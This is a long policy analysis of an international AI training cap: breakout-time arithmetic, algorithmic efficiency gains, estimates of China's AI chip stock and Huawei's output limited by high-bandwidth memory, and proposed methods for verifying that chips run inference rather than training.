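If both sides triple their fleets under a training cap, their shares of the world's compute do not change. It is fair to say that neither has gained if the only question is who would win a resumed race, since the state that stayed in the treaty could also train on its own larger fleet.

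Growth in the other side's fleet is little protection if the danger is that anybody builds the prohibited system at all. In the worked example, the length of the run depends only on how many chips the departing state has. Three million chips would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 10 days, however many the other side had. If both fleets grow, two states could break out quickly instead of one.

The same problem appears in Gan's model, where the leader may also be tempted to cheat. Suppose a secret programme run by the leader would gain a decisive advantage once it made as much progress as it makes in the first 12 months at full speed. Growing compute shortens the time needed to make that progress, so the agreement ends in month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

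A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months using only its own research. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main case, more than either government would pay for. An agreement that lets a follower's chip production catch up with the leader's could therefore undermine itself, even if the leader's fleet kept growing.

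The leader, however, may gain more time from better protection of its research secrets than from limits on the follower's chips. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the diffusion of research secrets lengthens it to 14.9. Gan does not consider what either measure would cost, and the comparison covers only a breakout on the first day, when the follower has had no time to accumulate chips. A limit on chips would be worth more later in the pause.

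### If each run needs fewer operations

Better algorithms can reduce the training FLOP in the formula much faster than plants can add chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 81 over four years, while the fleet in the worked example grows by a factor of three.

A model that needed 10²⁸ FLOP when the treaty began would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ when the state withdrew. A million chips would train it in less than four days, and 3 million in just over one. With the 60-day delay, breakout would take 64 days under the ceiling and 61 without it. Four years earlier, having three times as many chips would have shortened breakout by 193 days.

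So algorithms may matter more than chips, and a ceiling would be a weak safeguard in a treaty that left research unrestricted. This is a particular problem for Plan A, which makes research public. The reader who proposed "Plan A*", which combines few chips with unrestricted research, hoped it would gain decades. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a tenfold cut in the fleet would offset only about two years of progress in algorithms.

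But the estimate comes from a period without a treaty, when developers could test their ideas on very large clusters. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 overview of the industry, lists compute for experiments alongside labour as an input to algorithmic progress. If compute for experiments is scarce, a ceiling on chips should slow algorithmic progress as well.

Some improvements also need scale to be useful. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers confined to small runs could easily overlook it, and a state with few chips would benefit from it less. For Davidson's question, whether AI could improve itself very quickly through software alone, the expected effect of scale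 is small. This is a guess, but the effect could be larger under a treaty that banned big runs for years, because nobody could check which methods worked at full size.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed how little compute some leading models had needed. Its chief science officer wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) in response to OpenAI's proposal that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

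Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that some of the models had needed much less training compute, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026.

In the worked example, a million chips would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days, and 100,000 chips would take 29 days. To make that run take a year, a treaty would have to limit the state to about 8,000 chips, which would leave a large country very few for permitted uses. If a prohibited model needed no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a ceiling of a million chips would offer almost no protection, because nearly all the breakout time would be conversion delay.

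On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, citing Plan A as an example. Plan A calls for publishing better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if small clusters are enough to exploit them.

In reply, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so its strongest ones may have used more compute. Nesov guessed that one of these, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that with methods discovered since, a model of the same level would take about 10²⁶. A stronger model would still need more, and Nesov guessed about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the next, larger one. At that size, with the 60-day delay, tripling the fleet from 1 million chips to 3 million would cut breakout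 time from 103 days to 74, so a ceiling that kept the fleet at 1 million would preserve about a month.

Anthropic's figures also cover only what a company that already had the methods needed to train a finished model, and leave out the experiments that led up to it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a state without its methods would need more compute for the same result.

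That hidden part could be large. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI companies down, gives an invented example of a company that uses 66 percent of all its compute for research on new capabilities. A company that ran a million chips at 40 percent utilisation and split its compute that way would use about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year on such research, more than 80 times the compute of one 10²⁶ FLOP run. A state might therefore need a large fleet even if the final run were small, unless it had stolen or copied the methods.

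Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence against relying on a high FLOP threshold, and against a loose ceiling if the dangerous model needs little compute to train. It is weaker evidence that chips no longer matter, since McCandlish still described compute as an important basis for AI research.

### Permitted inference that speeds up research

A state can also use its permitted chips to prepare for a breakout. If the training cap exempts inference, the state could run thousands of copies of an existing model to write training software, search for better algorithms and design experiments. None of this would exceed the cap, and the results would be ready on the day the state withdrew.

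So far the measured benefit is modest. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is one part of the work, and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments. Models have improved since then, but better evidence is hard to get. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the question inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, and the researchers reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

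Even a modest speed-up would add up over a long pause. If AI made algorithmic progress 1.2 times as fast, four years would bring nearly five years' worth of improvement. If the FLOP needed would otherwise fall by two-thirds a year, it would fall by a factor of about 195 over those four years instead of 81. This would shorten the final run almost as much as tripling the fleet.

More chips can run more copies of a model, and those copies can do more AI research. A training cap that let the chip fleet grow would therefore let the amount of AI research labour grow every year, even if no one breached the cap. This, unlike the progress of algorithms in general, is a reason to want a tighter limit on chips.

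As another remedy, Dean and Larsen suggest limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. In their example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their AI research is done by AI. This information could help outsiders check such a limit.

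A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research works less well if the fleet keeps growing. If the fleet tripled, 20 percent of it would equal 60 percent of the original fleet, and capabilities research would have nearly as much compute as before the limit. A state that withdrew could also move the other 80 percent back to research as soon as it had converted the machines.

### Choosing the breakout time first

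The objections all make it hard to name a safe number of chips once and for all. A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would have negotiators choose the breakout time first and adjust everything else to fit. The idea comes from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the proposal calls for limits under which a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one. One year might be enough for governments to react, but any estimate could be wrong by a wide margin.

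Under this proposal, negotiators can trade permitted capability against permitted chips. A stronger permitted model leaves less work to do in a breakout and can help more with that work, so the fleet has to be smaller to keep breakout time the same. For example, a pause with OpenAI's GPT-6 and a maximum of N chips might have about the same breakout time as a pause with the weaker Fable 5.0 and 2N chips. If somebody leaked a better algorithm, the authority in charge could order the strongest permitted model deleted or reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold.

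Some evidence suggests that the starting model matters a great deal. Radar Digital notes that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic achieved much of the improvement through reinforcement learning. A state that leaves a treaty with a strong permitted model could improve it the same way, and would need fewer FLOP than a state that began from nothing.

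The exchange rate between models and chips is a guess, however, and no one has shown how to measure it. Deleting a model is also hard to verify, since a copy fits on ordinary storage, and anyone who does delete one can still use the best model whose weights are already public. Chips are easier to count than copies of a file, so in practice an agreement would have to rely mainly on a ceiling on chips.

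The formula at the start of this section gives that ceiling. With the same 60-day delay, a state could hold about 430,000 chips and keep breakout time at two years if the dangerous model needed 10²⁸ FLOP beyond what the permitted models already provide. At 10²⁷ FLOP it could hold 43,000, and at 10²⁶ it could hold 4,300. Halving the remaining FLOP halves the number of chips the state could hold, as in the proposal's example.

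These ceilings assume that the state gets no new chips after it leaves. If it withdrew with no AI chips but had plants that could make 750,000 a year, and the state used each chip as soon as it arrived, it would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 168 days and one of 10²⁸ in 531. To keep even the larger run two years away, a treaty would have to limit the plants to less than about 400,000 chips a year, even with a fleet ceiling of zero.

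## Production estimates: how large a fleet China can build

China's chip industry will produce roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and some 3 million will probably be in the country by the end of the year. Both figures are outsiders' estimates and could be far off. Much of the output depends on foreign memory that China bought before export controls or has smuggled in since, so its plants could not yet sustain this pace alone.

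### The chips China already has

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by the newsletter ChinaTalk. It adds up the computing power Chinese companies get through every channel.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
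| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts and sold China special models that are easy to trace. The largest group is 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia cut the H20's computing speed to satisfy export rules but kept its memory bandwidth high, so it is arguably better than an H100 for inference. H100-equivalents are therefore a fairer measure of a fleet's capacity for training than for inference.

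For Chinese-designed chips, ChinaTalk relied on company reports and Epoch AI's data. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller designers make up the rest.

Smuggled chips are much harder to count. ChinaTalk gave each uncertain input, such as the number of undetected shipments, a range of possible values, then drew from those ranges 200,000 times and took the median result. Its estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after a plot by Supermicro executives to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips came to light.

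Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws mainly on indictments and press investigations, and counts only hardware that physically entered China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* provides a separate check from customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

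The true number may be higher still. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If they provide as much computing per watt as OpenAI's fleet, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's table, but they hardly belong in a breakout reserve. They are in Malaysia and other countries, and their owners could disconnect a Chinese customer within hours of a withdrawal. ChinaTalk also doubts that distant data centres suit large training runs, though a reader replied that Chinese rules on sending data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. Excluding rented chips, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, or 2 million with Epoch AI's figure for smuggling. Chinese-designed chips were a little under half of the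 larger total, smuggled chips a third, and legal imports the rest.

Two other methods give similar totals. A day after its first estimate, ChinaTalk published a second by a different author, who worked from the computing that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. It also came to 2.8 million, though its author admitted to a good deal of "vibes-based guessing" and warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1.59 million petaFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure without the rented chips.

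None of these counts subtracts chips that have failed. Adding domestic output in 2026 to the 2 million gives the estimate of about 3 million chips by the end of that year, which doesn't account for new smuggling or failures.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei makes most of China's accelerators, so estimates of Chinese output are mainly estimates of Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 figure matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's plans.

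Epoch AI based its estimate on memory, the scarcest part. It estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source, worked out which Ascend model could use that memory, and divided by the amount each chip needs. The last column below multiplies the resulting chip counts by each model's speed.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
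| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own estimate of Huawei's total production is 880,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of domestic production by computing power, so all Chinese designers together would make about 1.1 million. About two-fifths of Huawei's production depends on foreign memory, and only a seventh of it uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

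Sales figures match the production estimates less closely. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* implies an average of $8,000 for each of 1.5 million chips, while Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for the 950DT. Both can be right if the other models are much cheaper or if Huawei, which keeps at least some chips for its own data centres, keeps many of them. Otherwise Huawei is making fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates.

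Estimates for 2025 differ even more. In June of that year, the US Department of Commerce said China would make 200,000 AI chips. People familiar with Huawei's plans put the number at 300,000 to 400,000, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Part of the difference probably comes from definitions, since a chip that Huawei assembles from foreign parts may or may not count as Chinese-made. When investigators took apart an Ascend 910C, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. A count of only the chips that Chinese plants could produce from start to finish would have missed most such chips.

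### Logic wafers and yields

SMIC has no EUV lithography machines. It makes its finest chips with older deep-ultraviolet machines, exposing the same layer several times to draw lines too fine for a single exposure. The extra steps take time, and each can go wrong. Epoch AI expects this to limit SMIC to 5-nanometre-class processes until at least 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to.

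Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the chance that a die has none drops exponentially as its area grows. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor with a 70 percent yield. At the same defect density, 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

Yield falls as dies get larger, which helps to explain why Huawei's newer Ascend 950 is slower than its Ascend 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, 18 percent of the larger dies and 35 percent of the smaller ones would work, so one wafer would give about seven 910Cs or 25 950s. The wafer of 950s would deliver more than twice as much computing power in total.

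On these assumptions, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take about 5,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Even at half the assumed yield, Huawei would need only a sixth of the 2026 capacity. SemiAnalysis concluded that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else, and noted that Huawei is building its own fabs, some of them outside export controls.

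Logic is therefore the least of China's difficulties, though there is some disagreement about how good the dies are. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire took the weaker 950 as a sign that SMIC might be struggling, and suspected that TSMC had made most or even all of the earlier Ascends. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei's proxies in 2023 and 2024. SMIC's own yields will matter more as that supply runs out.

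### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Huawei can't finish most of its best chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which foreign suppliers are no longer allowed to sell to China. Chinese firms bought around 13 million stacks before the export controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of them in 2026. After that, Chinese output of chips with HBM will be limited by how much memory domestic makers and smugglers can supply.

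The domestic supply of HBM comes mainly from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites an October 2026 Reuters report that only 20 to 30 percent of the company's HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, was usable. SK Hynix, the market leader, gets around 70 percent. CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. In testing, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. That would still be enough for the Ascend 950DT, which Epoch AI estimates needs HBM3-class memory or better.

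CXMT had not begun volume production of HBM3E by early December 2026. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* described small quantities, and EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026), from early December, reported limited output with volume orders still to come. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* put mass production in 2027 at the earliest; risk production means trial runs before a process is fully proven. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

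These reports cast some doubt on Epoch AI's September estimate. The 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM would need almost a million stacks, four for each chip, which seems unlikely from an industry that had no volume production in late November. Without those chips, Huawei's output for the year would be about a seventh lower.

Huawei sells the 950DT with HBM under its own brand, but Downing notes that it has not named the manufacturer. The custom memory on the 950PR is probably not HBM. Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that the modules sit too far from the processor to be HBM, and thinks they are closer to the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. With this memory, the 950PR moves data at half the speed of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, where slow memory does the least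 harm.

Rising prices also suggest a shortage. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in September as memory became more expensive.

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM each month: 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator, and assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 percent to 65 percent as rivals compete for it. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM.

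If CXMT raised its yield from 25 percent to SK Hynix's 70, it would get nearly three times as much memory from the same wafers. A treaty that froze the number of machines in China's memory plants would not prevent this.

### Packaging and Huawei's roadmap

Packaging limited the world's supply of accelerators in 2024 and early 2025, but it is a relative strength of Chinese industry. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Epoch AI assumes that memory will stay scarcer than packaging through 2028. If packaging or logic turned out to be scarcer than memory, its production estimates would be too high.

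Huawei's plans rely more on packaging. The company intends to double the performance of its accelerators with each generation, from the 950 in 2026 to the 960 and then to the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will probably increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies have lower yields, and a large package that fails wastes more good silicon.

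In September 2026 Huawei split the Ascend 960 into two chips and moved the training version up by three quarters, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The training chip was due at the end of 2027 and should now arrive early that year. Huawei also presented a design for linking a million processors, and admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The earlier launch gives Huawei a better chip but no more memory to build it with, so the new date is little help in estimating how many it can make.

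### McGuire's forecast a year later

In December 2025, just after the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, McGuire argued against the sales on the grounds that Huawei was falling behind. He estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

Those percentages come from what McGuire called very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's output: 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. He assumed that Nvidia's output would grow by half each year, from 4.5 million chips to about 10 million, and that each new generation would be much faster than the last. In his central case, Huawei made half as many chips, and its share was under 3 percent, falling to 1 percent in 2027. The aggressive assumptions favoured Huawei and made his case harder to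 prove, which gives the forecast some credibility.

So far Huawei has done better than McGuire's central case. Epoch AI puts its output at 800,000 chips for 2025, which matches his aggressive assumption, and 1.5 million for 2026, midway between the two cases. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is still much as McGuire predicted. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, fewer than he assumed but equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of that, or 6 percent at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's ranges.

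Nobody can test the forecast for 2027 yet. Huawei may not make even two million chips if its foreign memory runs out and CXMT's yields stay low. Epoch AI estimates that output with Chinese HBM will be around 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Smuggling worth over $40 billion in a year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise that to 11 percent.

SemiAnalysis's more optimistic figures are for logic dies without memory, so they do not contradict these estimates. Much of the other optimism in the press is about market share. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports one such projection, but Chinese designers could reach that share simply because Nvidia had stopped selling in China.

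### The American lead

By the latest estimate, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* used customs records and domestic production data to work out where accelerators have gone since 2022. It found 72 percent in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Other ways of counting give somewhat different answers. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents was 14 percent of a world total of 20 million in the spring, but the 2.8 million includes rented chips, which customs records list under the country where they are located, such as Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts by owner, attributes over 70 percent of the world's computing power to five American companies.

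China is much further behind in producing AI chips than in its stock of them, because it has imported so many. In 2026, Nvidia alone is making about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. If imports stop, China's share of the world's stock will probably shrink, since Nvidia's 2026 shipments exceed the stock the whole world had in the spring.

For a breakout, though, the number of chips matters more than the share. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and there were about as many in China. That was a small part of the world's total, but it was enough for OpenAI to develop frontier models and serve around a billion people. China's chips belong to many companies that have their own customers, but a government that had decided to break out could requisition them.

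China already has about seven times the 430,000 H100-equivalents that the breakout formula allows if a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP is to stay two years away. To meet that ceiling, it would have to destroy or give up most of its existing chips. Limiting future production could not reduce its stock to that level for years.

### Growth under a training cap

Suppose a treaty capped training from the start of 2027 but did not limit chip production. In a slow-growth case, imports and smuggling end, and China's plants make a million H100-equivalents a year through 2030. If every chip kept working, the fleet would grow from 3 million to 7 million. If chips lasted only four years, the original 3 million would be gone by the end of 2030, leaving 4 million, nearly all made in China. The fleet would have grown by only a third, but other countries could no longer slow its replacement by refusing to sell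 China AI chips.

The fast case depends on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) China can make. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese plants start 2 million wafers of ordinary memory a month by the end of 2030 and turn 30 percent of them into HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, four to six times the country's current total. Some analysts expect 1.4 million wafers a month, which would lower the range to about 8 to 13 million. Epoch AI warns that the calculation is very rough, partly because nobody has published specifications for the chips Huawei will be making by then.

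A production quota would thus have little effect at first and a large effect later. The matching limit on plants, for a state with no fleet, is about 400,000 H100-equivalents a year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output in 2026 is at most 120,000, but it should pass 400,000 before 2028 if CXMT's expansion goes to plan. (Adding the 950PRs, which have slower memory, would already put Huawei above the limit.) If a quota were agreed after that point, China would have to leave working plants idle rather than just forgo plants it has yet to build.

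Imports could grow faster than either case, and they depend mostly on Washington. McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The first year's sales alone would have more than doubled the number of H100-equivalents in China. But in April ChinaTalk found the orders in "regulatory limbo", and Tom's Hardware later put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. CNAS estimated that the looser rules of January 2026 offered China twice what its own fabs could make, but China has so far bought very little under them.

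The United States might still sell accelerators to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a conflict in American policy between bargaining over the export controls and enforcing them strictly, with something in between the most likely result. If the United States signed a training cap and kept selling accelerators, it would add to the reserve of chips it feared. It could stop legal sales without China's consent, but smuggling is harder to stop. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing power.

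### Chips that could train a model together

National totals don't show how many of China's chips are in clusters with links fast enough for a large training run. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (July 2025), Epoch AI judged the domestic supply too scattered among developers and too prone to defects for training at the largest scale. Many smuggled chips may also be in small batches, and Nvidia will not repair them.

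Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, all Ascend chips. It should reach 141,000 in early 2028. Its current computing power is only 7 percent of that of the largest American site, but at 40 percent utilisation it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

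Ascend chips may not reach 40 percent. Researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, while its specifications suggest 77 percent. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not get a run to finish. Since then, the delivery company Meituan has claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If the claim is true, the software problems that stopped DeepSeek no longer rule out large runs on Chinese chips.

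The estimates could also miss hidden production. Analysts work from company reports, customs data, leaks and satellite images, and a government hiding a packaging line or a warehouse of memory would try to keep it out of all these sources. The figures for 2025 differ by a factor of four even though there was no treaty to evade. Under a treaty, a state would have more to gain from hiding chips, and its companies might publish less.

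Production totals also don't show what the chips are for. Half of the accelerators Huawei is making in 2026 are 950PRs, which are designed for inference and would be a poor choice for training. But the 950DT uses the same processor with faster memory, so as HBM becomes easier to get, the same logic lines can supply chips much better suited to training. Chinese chipmakers have strong commercial reasons to make both, and production figures could look the same whether a fleet was meant only to serve customers or a government was saving it for a breakout.

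## Technical studies: telling inference from training

Production figures do not show what chips are used for, so a treaty that caps training but not chip production depends on inspectors who can confirm that the chips only run existing models. Inspectors cannot tell this from what a single chip computes, because training and inference use the same basic arithmetic. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest examining how chips communicate, how much power they draw, what records their operators keep, or the code itself.

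The check also has to cover nearly all of the computing work. A million H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ useful operations a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP that year, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.8 percent of the work. For the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they could miss only about one part in 12,600. If the number of chips tripled, these margins would shrink by two-thirds, so a training cap gets harder to verify as the number of chips grows.

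### Why training needs faster links

To train a large model, developers usually give each of many groups of chips its own copy of the model and different data to work on. At each step, every group computes a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's numbers, and the groups combine their gradients before starting the next step. A gradient is about as large as the model itself. Groups of chips that serve users have no gradients to combine. They receive questions and send answers as tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

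Inference requires far less traffic between groups of chips than training does. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), a report of a speech by Huawei's rotating chairman, puts China's inference at about 500 trillion tokens a day. At four bytes a token, that is 23 gigabytes a second for the whole country, or about 1 percent of what a single Ascend 950 can exchange with other chips. Spread over 2 million chips in groups of 128, it is about 1.5 megabytes a second for each group. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has a gradient of 2 terabytes. Sending that once at 1.5 megabytes a second would take about 15 days, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

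Scher and Thiergart would use this gap to separate inference from training. They would divide a fleet into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow connection to everything outside. Inspectors would check the networking equipment in person and by camera, without seeing any code. A pod could not take part in a larger training run, so nobody would need to trust the operator's account of what it was computing.

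A bandwidth limit works only if a pod is too small to break the cap by itself. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 128 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. They would take two and a half years to reach 10²⁵, the threshold Anthropic recommends, and almost 25 years to reach 10²⁶. Bandwidth limits therefore work better with a high cap, but Anthropic's disclosure about its own models is a reason to want a low one.

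Limiting connection speed would also affect permitted users, since a connection just fast enough for text would be too slow for images and video. And if developers learn to train across distant sites with much less communication, the same connection might no longer prevent a large training run.

### Other methods and their readiness

Inspectors could also measure power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips are. Inference has two stages, which differ on these measures. During prefill, when the model processes a prompt, the chips' arithmetic units stay busy and draw more power. During decode, when it generates the answer, they spend more time waiting for data from memory. Training has its own patterns, but Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise them with tolerable drawbacks, such as a 20 percent loss of speed.

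Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in measurements that start from a known case. An inspector reads the code once, confirms that it is ordinary inference, and records the power it draws and the traffic it produces. After that, the inspector monitors only the power and traffic, and reads the code again if the pattern changes. Scher and Thiergart cite earlier studies that successfully classified computing work from such measurements, but they do not know how stable the patterns would be over time.

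Rerunning parts of a training run checks the operator's records. The operator logs the data, settings and successive versions of a model, and a data centre that both governments trust repeats a few short segments to see if the results match. Building a data centre that both Washington and Beijing trust would be hard, since it would handle some of their most valuable secrets. The declared computation may also differ from what the chips performed, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. Discrepancies anywhere near that size across a large fleet would far exceed a margin of 0.8 percent.

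On-chip mechanisms would build some of the inspection into the hardware. In one design, a secure processor sits beside the accelerator in a box that destroys the accelerator if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record samples of the accelerator's memory or control which other chips the accelerator can communicate with. The American and Chinese governments would both have to trust this processor, and officials on each side would worry about hidden weaknesses if the other country made it.

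Resident inspectors need the least new technology because they can read the code, but they also need the most access. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of AI code in some possible futures to that of nuclear weapons' locations. Inspectors could live on site with limited contact with their own governments, but they might still doubt that the code they were shown was the code actually running.

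The estimates below are Scher and Thiergart's, and they call them rough.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limits between pods | High | Under 1 year |
| Measuring how busy chips are | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Power and traffic patterns, with temporary access to code | High | Under 2 years |
| Operators' records of work done | High | Under 1 year |
| Rerunning parts of declared training | Medium | 1–5 years |
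| Secure processors in or beside chips | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Chips that can only do inference | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Cutting the power | High | Under 1 year |

The estimates date from November 2024, so the methods that need less than two years could be ready by now if somebody started work on them at once. The development times are also a poor guide to how long two governments would take to agree on a design or install it across a million chips.

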